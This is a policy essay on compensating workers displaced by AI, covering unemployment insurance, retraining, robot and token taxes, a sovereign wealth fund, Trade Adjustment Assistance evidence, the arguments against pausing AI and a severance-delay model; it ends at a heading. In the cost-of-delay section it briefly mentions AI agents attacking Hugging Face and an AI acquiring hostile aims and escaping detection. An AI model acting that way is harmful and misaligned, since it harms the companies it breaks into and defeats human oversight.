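In October 2026 the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the unions, began a policy handbook with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other groups, Workshop and We Build Progress. The first brief, the Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook*, recommends larger and longer unemployment benefits, with wider and more uniform eligibility. It also recommends changing the incentives of American employers, who generally pay more tax when more of their former staff claim benefits and so have a reason to contest claims.

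A 2025 bill with similar aims would require every state to pay unemployment benefits for at least 26 weeks and replace 75% of a worker's average weekly earnings, up to a limit based on the state's average wage, according to NELP's *The Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act Will Help Workers*. Someone who had earned $1,000 a week could receive $750 a week, or $19,500 over 26 weeks. That is almost as much as the Las Vegas severance for ten years' service, but the payments would stop when the worker found a job. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), would also make the federal government pay the full cost of extended benefits, and would add weeks of benefits when unemployment is high.

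These benefits would suit a short recession better than the lasting loss of an occupation. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that Congress created unemployment insurance in the 1930s and did not design it to handle large, prolonged disruptions or retrain workers. It also pays nothing to people who have found worse jobs. Most of what displaced workers lose comes from lower pay in their next job, not from unemployment, according to *Is retraining displaced workers a good investment?*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago.

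In *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, Hertel-Fernandez (2026) proposes letting unions run unemployment benefits and retraining, as they have long helped to do in several European countries. Unemployed people would then come into contact with unions when they needed help, and might join. The scheme would cushion workers against job loss, and could later help slow AI if larger unions won more control over how employers use it.

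### Money for retraining

RAISE US, a bipartisan nonprofit, started in June 2026 with more than $500 million for education and training. According to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026), it plans to work with states and large employers, not the federal government, and hopes to secure AI's economic gains without making workers suffer.

How many workers that fund could retrain depends on the cost per person. The Century Foundation, a think tank, reported that the federal programme for workers displaced by trade spent an average of $13,623 on each person's training, while the general programme for displaced workers spent $2,861. $500 million would train about 37,000 people at the higher figure, or about 175,000, probably less well, at the lower one.

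*A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a tax credit for employers proposed by two members of the House, one from each party. The credit would cover 30% of the cost of training staff in AI skills, up to $2,500 per employee each year. It would help people who still have jobs, and a company could claim it for training half of a department to use AI and then dismiss the other half.

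### Taxes on automation

Sen. Bernie Sanders first proposed a "robot tax" in an October 2025 report, which warned that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade (Sanders's office, *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers*). Companies would pay for each position they replaced with a machine or an algorithm. The money would fund retraining and replace lost payroll taxes (FOX 10 Phoenix, *Senate report warns AI could eliminate 100M American jobs in next decade*). The report did not set a rate. Sanders later said of a bill, "Not tomorrow, but we will" (Washington Examiner, *Sanders plans ‘robot tax’ legislation to save jobs from AI*). Rinehart (2025), a critic of the tax, noted that Sanders's staff had used ChatGPT to estimate the job losses.

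The case for such a tax doesn't depend on that estimate. Employers pay payroll tax on wages but not on software, so the tax system favours software even when a person would do the job equally well for the same cost. Bill Gates has made this argument for taxing robots and AI.

Rep. Greg Casar's bill of August 2026 would tax companies that sell AI instead of counting replaced workers. According to his office's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a large AI company would pay a tax on either its AI revenue or the value of the tokens it sold (the small units of text or other data that a model processes), whichever tax was higher. Osmonbekov reported that the tax would start at 3% of revenue or 2% of token value while unemployment was 5% or lower. At those rates, the token tax would be higher only if the tokens were worth more than 1.5 times the company's taxable revenue.

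Some models are free to download, so nobody sells their tokens. For these models, the bill would tax companies that used them to reduce workforce costs. This closes a loophole, but it again raises the question of whether the model was the reason for a cut.

The proceeds would go to a new Work Protection Administration, which would create jobs in house-building, infrastructure, child care and care for the elderly. A displaced paralegal would get the chance of a different job, but the scheme would not replace her old salary. A 3% tax would raise $3 billion for every $100 billion of AI revenue, enough for 60,000 jobs at $50,000 each. That is very few compared with the Depression-level unemployment the bill's sponsors fear, so the scheme depends on how steeply the tax rate rises as people lose work.

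Amodei has also suggested a 3% tax on revenue from the use of models, with the money "redistributed in some way". He called it a reasonable solution although it was against his economic interest. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, went further, saying his company would be willing to pay a 10% tax on the tokens it used. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren have proposed taxes linked to data centres. These would raise the cost of build-out, and some of the proceeds would go to workers.

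### A public stake in AI companies

Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, released in June 2026, is much more ambitious. AI companies with annual sales above $200 million would pay a one-time 50% tax in their own shares, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A board of seven, chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would oversee the fund. Each year, Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value on dividends for the public and on services such as housing and health care. Sanders estimated that the first dividends would be about $1,000 per person.

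Paying $1,000 to each of roughly 340 million people would cost $340 billion a year. If that were the fund's entire 5% annual payout, the fund would need to hold $6.8 trillion of shares. Because it would own half of each company, the companies would have to be worth about $13.6 trillion together. The fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. Sanders acknowledged that many of the companies don't yet make a profit.

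The dividend is weak compensation for displacement. Even if the money arrived, $1,000 would replace only a small part of a lost salary, and people whose jobs were safe would receive the same amount. The fund's voting shares might matter more, since Sanders said the board could try to stop decisions that would lead to widespread job loss. He wants the public to be able to "say no" to harmful AI, so the fund is meant to restrain AI as well as pay people.

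OpenAI has proposed a "public wealth fund" to give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth, and Sam Altman met Sanders in June to discuss a public stake in the company. Trump also likes the idea of the public becoming "a partner" in AI. Amodei has suggested universal capital accounts or, if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, a universal basic income funded by taxes on AI companies or capital gains. These proposals would share wealth but don't include the veto Sanders wants.

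### Trade Adjustment Assistance

From 1962 to 2022, the US ran Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme started under Kennedy to compensate people who lost jobs to trade that benefited the country as a whole. Its history suggests that a government can promise to help displaced workers and then help very few of them.

The original law required workers to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss. For more than six years, the government approved none of the 26 applications it received. Congress loosened the test in 1974, and the government certified 1.3 million workers between 1975 and 1981. Under Ronald Reagan, Congress cut the payments and officials judged claims more harshly. The approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in both 1981 and 1982.

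In its later form, the programme worked like this:

1. A group of workers, or someone representing them, petitioned the Department of Labor.
2. An investigator decided whether the layoffs resulted from competing imports, from a move of production abroad, or from the effects of either on a supplier or customer.
3. If the investigator approved the petition, everyone who lost a job at that workplace during the relevant period could claim.
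4. Workers could receive free training and up to three years of extended unemployment benefits, provided they trained. Older workers could choose wage insurance.

Many people never got through this process. Economists estimate that competition from China cost up to two million American jobs in the early to mid-2000s, but from 2004 to 2006 the programme covered only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Those who got in received substantial help. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) reports that the programme spent $441 million on 21,286 people in 2021, or about $20,700 each.

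Unions came to call the programme "burial insurance", because it compensated workers for losing jobs that the unions would rather have saved. They still supported it, but put more effort into resisting tariff cuts. Business groups and conservatives thought it wasteful. Congress let it lapse in 2022, and the government has since helped only workers whose claims it had already approved.

### Whether retraining worked

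An official evaluation of Trade Adjustment Assistance by the research company Mathematica found in 2012 that the program didn't pay for itself. After four years, participants had almost caught up with other unemployed people in employment and earnings, but they hadn't made up for the time they spent training. Mathematica put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant, leaving aside any benefit from freer trade. Four years may be too short to judge training, and the study period included a deep recession. The participants may also have had worse prospects than the comparison group from the start.

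Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, avoided that last problem by comparing workers whose petitions went to lenient and strict investigators. Some investigators approved petitions much more readily than others in the same industry, and workers had no control over which one they got, so the comparison is a little like a lottery. Using 20 years of data, he found that retrained workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, though they gave up about $10,000 while they trained. They were also more likely to change industry and to move to places with better jobs.

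The gains faded over time, but only in states where training was short. The study measures the effect on borderline cases, because any investigator would approve an obvious one. It also covers workers who retrained while other occupations were still hiring. If AI changes many occupations at once, workers may find it harder to choose a course that will still be useful when they finish.

### Whether wage insurance worked

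Wage insurance pays part of the difference between a displaced worker's old wage and a lower new one. One programme paid half the difference, up to a total of $10,000. Someone who had earned $50,000 and took a job at $40,000 received $5,000 a year and reached the limit after two years. The programme was open to people aged 50 or over who earned no more than $50,000 in the new job. More than 30,000 people received payments between 2009 and 2021, averaging about $5,600.

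The subsidy should shorten unemployment by making lower offers more acceptable and by making any offer more valuable, which gives people more reason to look for work. It might also lead them to take bad jobs and stay in them after the payments end.

To see which happened, Hyman and colleagues followed 76,500 workers at about 1,000 firms and compared those just above the age limit with those just below it. People of 49 and 51 are otherwise much alike, but disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, which leads some people to stop working. The researchers therefore measured the same difference among workers whose petitions the government had refused, and subtracted it.

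Eligibility for wage insurance raised the chance of having a job by 8 to 17 percentage points during the first two years, but the effect disappeared after four years. Over those four years, eligible workers earned about $18,000 more, not counting the subsidy, than workers just too young to qualify, who earned $68,630 on average. Eligible workers also spent about four fewer months out of work and did not end up with lower wages. The government gained money overall because it paid less in unemployment benefits and collected more tax.

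This is the best evidence for any of the schemes, but the scheme studied was small. Fewer than 0.3% of people making new unemployment claims were eligible for it. If millions were eligible, some would take jobs that would otherwise have gone to other unemployed people, and employers might offer lower wages because they knew the state would top them up. An earlier Canadian experiment had only modest results, even though it paid 75% of the gap between people's old and new wages. Participants had to find full-time work within 26 weeks, and many couldn't. Wage insurance won't help much if AI leaves too few jobs to go back to.

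### Proving that AI took a job

The investigators' disagreements helped Hyman's research, but they also meant that two similar groups of workers could get different answers because different officials read their files. Investigators could demand confidential company records, but they still had to use a lot of discretion to separate the effects of trade from those of new technology.

AI would be harder to identify as the cause of a job loss than imports, which pass through customs. A firm might adopt AI in the same month that it loses a large customer, or leave jobs empty when people resign. A firm that has never used AI might close because a rival has used it to cut prices. A freelance translator might stop getting commissions.

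Employers' explanations for layoffs are unreliable because they depend on the audience. A company that wants to impress investors may say AI let it cut staff when the real reason was weak sales. If it had to pay for each job it automated, it would have good reason to blame weak sales even when AI was the cause. Politicians can also be careless about causes. As an example of bank layoffs caused by AI, Casar's office linked to a January 2024 story about Citigroup's $1.8 billion loss, which would have been a reason to cut jobs even without AI.

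Several bills would improve the data on AI-related layoffs. One, supported by senators from both parties, would track layoffs in which AI was a "substantial factor", a looser test than the "major cause" test that kept workers out of the trade programme in the 1960s. Another would make large employers and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs. Both would still rely heavily on what employers chose to admit.

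The Century Foundation has proposed that the Department of Labor keep a list of occupations affected by automation. Workers in a listed occupation would have less to prove to show that automation caused their job loss. Some people would qualify after losing their jobs for other reasons, while others would miss out because officials were slow to list their occupation. In Las Vegas, the notice clause makes the link between technology and a job loss easier to show, since the hotel has to identify a new technology in advance.

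The simplest answer is to help everyone who loses a job, whatever the cause. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* opposes a separate scheme for AI ("We don't need Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders") because nobody knows which workers AI will hurt. NELP's *AI Is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* reaches a similar conclusion from the pandemic, when Congress added a patchwork of new programmes to unemployment insurance instead of repairing it. The Economic Policy Institute adds that Congress could let a separate AI programme lapse whenever it came up for renewal, as it did with Trade Adjustment Assistance.

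Universal help weakens the link between gainers and losers that justified compensation. A tax on AI companies could partly restore it, because the industry would pay, although some of the money would go to people whom AI had not harmed. Nobody would have to prove why a particular job was lost. Leibenluft thinks universal help is fairer, because it would be perverse to give a well-paid worker displaced by AI much more help than a low-paid one who lost her job for another reason.

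## The case against slowing AI

Many opponents of a slowdown support helping displaced workers. They would rather pay for the damage AI does than give up its benefits, which they expect to be far larger. Some also fear losing a race with China, or giving any authority enough power to stop AI research everywhere.

### The cost of delay

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so he takes seriously the harm delay could do, even though he wants to slow AI development.

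The most detailed version of this argument comes from Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who imagined the paperclip AI. His paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) starts from the 170,000 people who die every day and counts only the interests of people alive today. He argues that a safe superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. He rejects Stuart Russell's comparison with Russian roulette because people who refuse to play are unharmed. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a dangerous operation when doing nothing is also fatal.

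In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. With it, they would keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old and live about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

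The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching, and it treats 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining lifespan or kill them. When his models allow for waiting while safety research reduces the risk, the best delay is usually less than ten years. In many cases he favors reaching artificial general intelligence quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before fully deploying it, because researchers would learn fastest once they had the real system to study.

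So even this argument allows for a pause, and the dispute is about its timing and length. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is about 0.76% of the world's population. Suppose AI would have saved them all. A one-year pause would still save more of today's people than it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points. Reducing the risk from Hubinger's 10% to 9% would be enough. Bostrom's models make waiting look more harmful because they give everyone a constant 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, about three times the actual rate.

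*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) also models a one-year pause, which makes customers wait a year longer for every improvement in AI. In its scenario, the pause cuts the chance of catastrophe by 44 to 60 percentage points, depending mostly on how much of what safety researchers learn stays useful. Cuts that large are possible only because the scenario starts with such a high risk. The model offers limited support for Bostrom's advice to hurry first and pause later. Waiting nine months to start the pause helps a little if half of the safety knowledge goes out of date and safety research becomes three times as productive. Otherwise, the best time to start is within about two months.

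In the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026), Daniel Castro writes that there is no empirical basis for putting a number on the risk of human extinction from AI. To cause extinction, he argues, AI would have to become vastly more capable, acquire hostile aims, gain resources, escape detection and overcome every remaining obstacle. He compares this fear to earlier worries that a particle collider would create a black hole that swallowed the planet. He adds that more capable AI could give researchers better tools for testing and security, so a slowdown might hold back safety as well.

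Castro says that researchers have demonstrated parts of this chain in controlled settings. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into a real company. His objection to made-up odds also applies to the benefits, since there is no historical record from which to estimate the chance that superintelligence would cure ageing. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. As for better tools, safety researchers could still use today's models during a pause on new ones.

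Advocates of slowing AI also reply that delay only postpones the gains, while extinction is permanent. Bostrom (2003), once the best-known source for this view, argued in *Astronomical waste* that utilitarians should maximise the safety of technological development rather than its pace, because so many future lives depend on humanity surviving. He estimated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of over ten million years.

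In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he reaches a different answer, mainly because he leaves out future generations. Anyone alive today who dies during a pause loses the gains from AI for good. He warned readers of the online version that a full judgement would have to consider other factors. People alive today also disagree about what is good for them. Olle Häggström, a 58-year-old Swedish mathematician, fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, and finds the case for hurrying "abhorrent".

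### Productivity and pay

In 2025 the AFL-CIO set up a task force to help states regulate AI at work. Robert Atkinson, head of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that includes Castro's centre, replied that limiting AI "will only lead to slower wage and economic growth". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces*, he said progress often comes from technologies that replace workers, such as lift operators and petrol station attendants. He wanted unions instead to press Congress for better programmes for displaced workers.

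The full argument has four steps:

1. Average pay can keep rising in the long run only if people produce more per hour.
2. AI will help them to do so.
3. Customers will spend what they save on other things, which will create new jobs.
4. Helping the people who lose their jobs costs far less than giving up the growth.

Economists on both the right and the left accept much of this. Stephen Moore, a conservative, expects the "single greatest productivity revolution" in American history to move workers into more valuable jobs (Compton, 2026, *AI could unleash 'single greatest productivity revolution' if Washington avoids overreach*). On the left, Dean Baker isn't sure that a boom is coming, but points out that AI could take all the jobs only if productivity rose enormously. Baker (2026) writes that productivity has been growing for more than 200 years and that "we have long known how to deal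 with it; we shorten work hours".

The evidence for the second step is still limited. Christos Makridis, a labour economist writing for InvestMacro (2026), finds that output, jobs and wages have grown in the industries most exposed to AI. The America First Policy Institute's *AI and the Labor Market* finds no evidence that AI has reduced wages or total employment, and counts jobs from the build-out among the gains. But in a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI's effects on jobs and productivity have been small so far. They attribute the recent rise in productivity growth to causes that predate generative AI.

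In *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying*, Pethokoukis (2026) accepts this finding but still expects AI to raise productivity. Fortune (2026) reported a similar split between Erik Brynjolfsson, who already saw productivity taking off, and Torsten Slok, who joked that AI was everywhere except in the economic data. The Congressional Budget Office has begun to include expected gains from AI in its forecasts. In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, CSIS warns that doing so could lead to serious policy mistakes if the gains don't arrive.

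Small average effects can hide harm to particular groups. Unemployment among new American graduates had risen by 1.6 percentage points to 5.6% by early 2026, and SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, thinks AI may be partly responsible. Long-run gains can also take longer than a career to arrive. The Yorkshire croppers, for example, gained little from the higher wages that factory workers would earn fifty years later.

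Unions' best reply is that workers don't automatically share in the gains from higher productivity. Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute (2026) agree with Atkinson that technology isn't the root of workers' problems, but blame employers' power. They want stronger unions, better social insurance and low unemployment. The shorter hours Baker discusses also depend on bargaining power, since an employer may prefer to lay off half the staff and keep the rest on full hours.

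Lorena Gonzalez, who co-chairs the AFL-CIO's task force, said that AI must not become "our next NAFTA", the 1994 trade deal that American unions blame for moving factory jobs to Mexico. Workers were supposed to get help then too, but Congress let the main programme for workers displaced by trade lapse three years before Atkinson recommended better programmes for displaced workers.

The third step would fail if AI could do both the old jobs and every new one. Lift operators found other work because there were still many jobs that machines couldn't do.

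### The race with China

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, ruled out a moratorium on AI development three days after Amodei's first essay. "We will lose our edge to China", he said (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). His argument assumes that the leader in AI gains a decisive military or economic advantage, that China would continue developing AI if the US stopped, and that the American lead is too short to last through a moratorium.

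Gao Wen, a computer scientist who advises the Chinese government on AI, told a Hong Kong forum in December that "development is paramount" (Faisal, 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). Other Chinese experts thought that Johnson and Amodei both wanted to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*). If each country sees the other's caution as a trick, neither has much reason to slow down first.

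*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates how long a leader could pause alone. In its model, a rival six months behind overtakes the leader after about twelve months, but this figure is largely an assumption built into the model.

Johnson also said that companies "can self-regulate" and should slow down if they want to. But if slowing down would lose the race, it would do so whether Congress or the companies made the decision. A company that slows down could also fall behind its competitors. Two months after Amodei called for pacing, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that his company was developing AI twice as fast as the year before.

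One reply is that the US could slow down a little and still stay ahead of China. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* that the real US advantage is having about nine times as much computing power, rather than being a few months ahead in research. If both countries devoted the same share of their chips to research, the US could cut its share by two-thirds and still have three times as much computing power for research as China. It could use the freed chips to deploy existing models. This argument supports slowing research but not stopping it completely, and it holds only while the US keeps its lead in chips.

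Another reply to the race argument is that countries could stop together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty based on the premise that a halt needs global enforcement, because superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. A country could also promise to pause only if its rivals did, and it would lose nothing if they refused. The race argument applies to such a promise only if a rival could cheat undetected.

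The draft concedes that the US and China aren't yet worried enough to sign a treaty. In October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). But the White House had just agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei applauded. The hotline falls far short of a treaty, but it suggests that the two governments see some shared danger. Winning the race would gain either country little if neither can control what it builds.

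### The powers a halt would need

A lasting ban would have to restrict research into better algorithms as well as computing power, because progress in one can make up for limits on the other. The draft treaty would restrict both for this reason. Inspectors can find a large data centre fairly easily, but to suppress an algorithm, governments would have to watch researchers and censor what they publish. As algorithms improved anyway, dangerous models would need fewer chips, so inspectors would have to watch more people. A government could use the same powers against its opponents, or secretly exempt its own laboratories.

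Bostrom still takes the risk of extinction seriously in 2026, but he warns that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. Johnson rejected the idea of a transnational AI agency.

Other critics expect the largest AI companies to shape the rules in their own favour. Experts quoted in ChinaTechNews' *The Complex Landscape of AI Development* (2026) thought that a slowdown could protect market leaders from competition, and that small firms might struggle to afford to comply with strict rules. The Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) accused the American companies of wanting to keep their dominance, and cited their preparations to sell shares to the public. However, ChinaTechNews reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had delayed their share sales over safety, and that this had also made critics suspicious. The companies can't answer the accusation if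 critics treat both selling shares and delaying the sale as proof of bad faith. The Global Times belongs to the Chinese state, which has its own interest in the AI race.

Advocates of slowing AI can reduce these dangers by asking for less. A two-year pause on the largest training runs would require inspecting a limited number of data centres, and could exempt small firms. Power would not necessarily be better spread without a halt. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the White House's message to AI companies in September as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". That leaves a few executives to decide what to build, and the first to control a superintelligence could become more powerful than any inspector.

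### What each argument counts against

| Argument | Strongest against | Weakest against |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of delay | A long or permanent halt to development | A short pause that makes AI much safer |
| Productivity | Limits on how employers use AI | A pause on new models |
| Race with China | One country stopping development or build-out alone | A verified pause by all the leading countries |
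| Dangerous powers | A permanent worldwide ban | Union contracts and short, narrow pauses |

The delay to AI's benefits is the only objection that applies directly to slowing development even if every country takes part. The productivity argument is mainly about deployment, which could continue during a pause on new models. Carollo and colleagues found that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. These firms could therefore use existing models more during a pause, but they would miss the larger gains that better models might bring.

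The race argument is almost entirely about one country slowing down alone. A contract that keeps AI out of a newsroom doesn't help China build a better model. The obvious way to avoid acting alone is a treaty, but a stricter treaty would require more of the powers that the fourth argument warns about.

Parrack's case for slower research, one of the best replies to Johnson, relies on the American lead in computing power. Campaigners who block new data centres only in the US would reduce that lead and weaken the argument.

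## Whether compensation slows or speeds AI

Both supporters and opponents of slowing AI favour compensation. Robert Atkinson wants more help for displaced workers so that automation can go ahead, while Bernie Sanders wants AI companies to pay for such help and also wants to halt the development of advanced AI. Each could be right about his own scheme, because compensation can either slow AI development or speed it up.

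If employers have to pay the workers they replace, replacing them costs more, and some employers will wait until the technology gets cheaper. This cost effect slows deployment. But workers who expect a decent payment, whoever provides it, have less reason to strike, vote or campaign against automation. This consent effect speeds deployment, and it may also weaken the pressure for limits on development. Sterri and Skjelbred's advice to let job losses mount depends on the consent effect being strong.

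### How long severance delays an employer

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose replacing one worker with AI is worth V = $100,000 to a firm, counting all future savings in today's money. The cost of replacing the worker, K, falls continuously at a rate of 30% a year, which makes it about 26% lower after twelve months. The firm must also pay the worker severance of C, so it replaces the worker once K + C is no more than V.

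Without severance, the firm acts when K reaches $100,000. If C is $20,000, it has to wait until K reaches $80,000. The delay is the time K takes to fall from V to V − C:

delay = ln(V / (V − C)) / 0.3 = ln(100,000 / 80,000) / 0.3 ≈ 0.74 years

Severance of $20,000, the amount due after ten years' service under the Las Vegas hotel contracts, would delay the firm by about nine months. The $2,000 due after one year would delay it by less than four weeks, and severance of $50,000 would delay it by 2.3 years.

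The delay also depends on how quickly the technology gets cheaper. If K fell at 10% a year, $20,000 in severance would delay employers by more than two years, but at 60% the delay would be only four and a half months. Severance therefore delays employers least when AI is improving fastest.

If the state pays the $20,000 from general taxation, the compensation doesn't delay replacement in this way. The firm owes the same taxes whether or not it replaces anyone, so C is zero in its calculation and it acts as soon as K reaches $100,000.

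A tax on AI has a small effect. Suppose the firm spends all of K on taxed AI and the seller passes on the whole tax. A 3% tax, the starting rate of the revenue tax in Greg Casar's bill, would delay the firm by ln(1.03) / 0.3 years, or about five weeks.

### What the example leaves out

The firm in the example buys as soon as it can break even, but it would profit more by waiting for K to fall further. If the $100,000 consists of equal savings every year forever and the interest rate is 5%, the most profitable time to buy is when K has fallen to about $14,300 without severance, or $11,400 with it. The firm then buys much later in both cases, but severance still adds nine months, because K takes the same time to fall by a fifth whatever its starting level.

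Other omissions make severance look more powerful than it is. Employers owe no severance to people who resign, so if a fifth of a department resigns each year, an employer that can wait three years will lose about half of the staff without paying any. A severance law may even lead some employers to replace workers sooner, while Congress is still debating it. A firm that planned to replace ten people next year could save $200,000 by doing it before the law took effect.

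Severance also makes hiring people riskier. Fornino (2021) modelled American manufacturing and found that cheaper robots by themselves eliminated few jobs, but that the fear of automation looked justified once the model included large hiring and firing costs. An employer that expects to pay $20,000 to dismiss a worker may prefer to fill the next vacancy with a machine.

The example covers only deployment. An AI company that waits nine months longer for some of its sales has less money to spend on its next model, but investors who expect those sales to arrive may well make up the difference.

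### Taxing automation when compensation falls short

If a government could identify everyone who lost out to a new technology and pay each of them the right amount, it would have no economic reason to slow the technology. In practice it can't, as Trade Adjustment Assistance showed. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) cites an estimate that the programme paid less than one extra cent for every dollar American workers lost to trade disruption.

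Several groups of economists have asked whether a government that can't fully compensate workers should tax automation instead. They generally conclude that it should, but only lightly and often temporarily.

In Lehr and Restrepo's model, when a machine can do the work of an occupation, wages there fall and workers move to other occupations, but slowly. The model implies that Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and factory workers, left them at a rate of only 2.7% a year. Their incomes fell by 12% between 1985 and 2000 and took until 2025 to recover. A tax on the machines supports wages while workers are stuck in the occupation, and it becomes less useful as they leave.

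Beraja and Zorzi (2024) conclude in *Inefficient Automation* that firms automate too fast, even by the standards of a government that doesn't care about inequality. Displaced workers who will eventually earn good wages again could get by in the meantime by borrowing against those wages, but banks mostly won't lend to them on that basis. Firms decide when to automate without considering how badly these workers need money now.

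Age matters most in the model in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017). Older workers chose their occupations before robots became cheap and can no longer retrain, while younger people can choose with robots in mind. A robot tax helps the older workers until they retire. Bill Gates made a different argument, that a robot tax should replace the lost taxes on wages. In the model, automation raises total tax revenue, so the government has no shortfall to cover.

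*Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (Costinot and Werning, 2022) makes fewer assumptions about how robots work and relies on estimates of how robots have changed wages at each income level. A government can tax high earners more than low earners, but it can't easily set a separate rate for each kind of worker, so it can use a robot tax to narrow the wage gap before income tax applies.

| Model | Assumption behind the result | Tax rate | Duration | What the tax falls on |
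|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lehr and Restrepo | Displaced workers change occupation very slowly | 7.5–10% | Full rate in 1985–95, then a decline to 1% by 2020 in the quickest version | Use of automation technology |
| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers can't borrow enough | About 5% at first, 7% after a decade | Roughly zero by year 25 | Investment in automation |
| Rebelo and colleagues | Older workers can't retrain | 5.1%, then 2.2%, then 0.6% | One decade at each rate from 2018, then zero | Purchases of robots |
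| Costinot and Werning | Governments can't tax each kind of worker differently | 3.78–6.42% | No fixed end, but the rate may fall as robots spread | Robots that firms use |

Costinot and Werning's rates come from an April 2022 draft. That December, Dizikes (2022) reported in *Should we tax robots?* that the published version gave a lower range, 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. Werning told him that people who want a steep robot tax are "qualitatively right, but quantitatively off".

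A small tax can still cause a long delay. In Beraja and Zorzi's model, automation takes 16 years to get halfway without a tax and 22 years with one. But a 7% tax would delay the firm in the invented example by less than three months. Beraja and Zorzi matched their model to American wages since 1980, when automation spread slowly, while the cost in the invented example falls very fast. If AI gets cheaper much faster than earlier machines did, a tax of this size will probably cause a much shorter delay than in the economists' models.

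Under their tax, workers whose jobs firms automate gain the equivalent of 0.80% of their consumption, but other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. Beraja and Zorzi estimate that giving the average worker whose job is automated about $20,000 in wage supplements would help that worker as much as the tax would. The total cost would far exceed the budget of Trade Adjustment Assistance. In this model, generous compensation substitutes for a slowdown, because a government willing to spend that much would have less reason to slow automation.

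### Why these models don't favour slower development

All these taxes fall on adoption. A firm would pay more to use a robot, but engineers could go on designing better ones.

Lehr and Restrepo also estimated that slower technological progress would bring no gain in the case of routine jobs, even without a tax. A small tax deters only the machine purchases that barely pay for themselves, so the economy loses little output, and the government can return the revenue to households. Slower progress makes every machine in use less productive and raises no revenue. With the best tax in place, faster progress is always better. In an earlier version of their paper, Costinot and Werning likewise wrote that technological progress is "always welcome".

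These models weigh lower wages against higher output and leave out any chance that better technology kills people, so their conclusion is not evidence against a pause for safety. Lehr and Restrepo also assume that technology improves along a fixed path whatever the tax. But AI companies pay for research partly out of sales, so a tax on the use of AI could slow development somewhat, even though it was meant to slow deployment.

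Two papers from 2026 apply this reasoning to AI. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* finds that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once people who do cognitive work start to consider manual jobs, which could happen soon. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* considers taxing the workers whose pay AI raises and using the money to hold other workers' wages steady. The tax rate required first rises and then falls as AI becomes more productive. This approach compensates the workers who lose out, with no obvious effect on the cost of AI.

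*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues that workers who lose their jobs buy less, but the firm that dismissed them bears only part of the lost sales. With ten similar firms, each bears a tenth of the demand lost through its own automation, and the proposed tax would charge it for the other nine-tenths. The tax would slow automation just as much if the government returned the revenue to all firms in equal shares, but displaced workers would then get nothing. The paper recommends giving them the money instead, but warns that generous payments may weaken their reason to retrain.

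An automation tax that funds compensation slows AI only through the tax, which makes AI more expensive. The payments may speed AI up if they make workers less hostile to it.

### The price of consent

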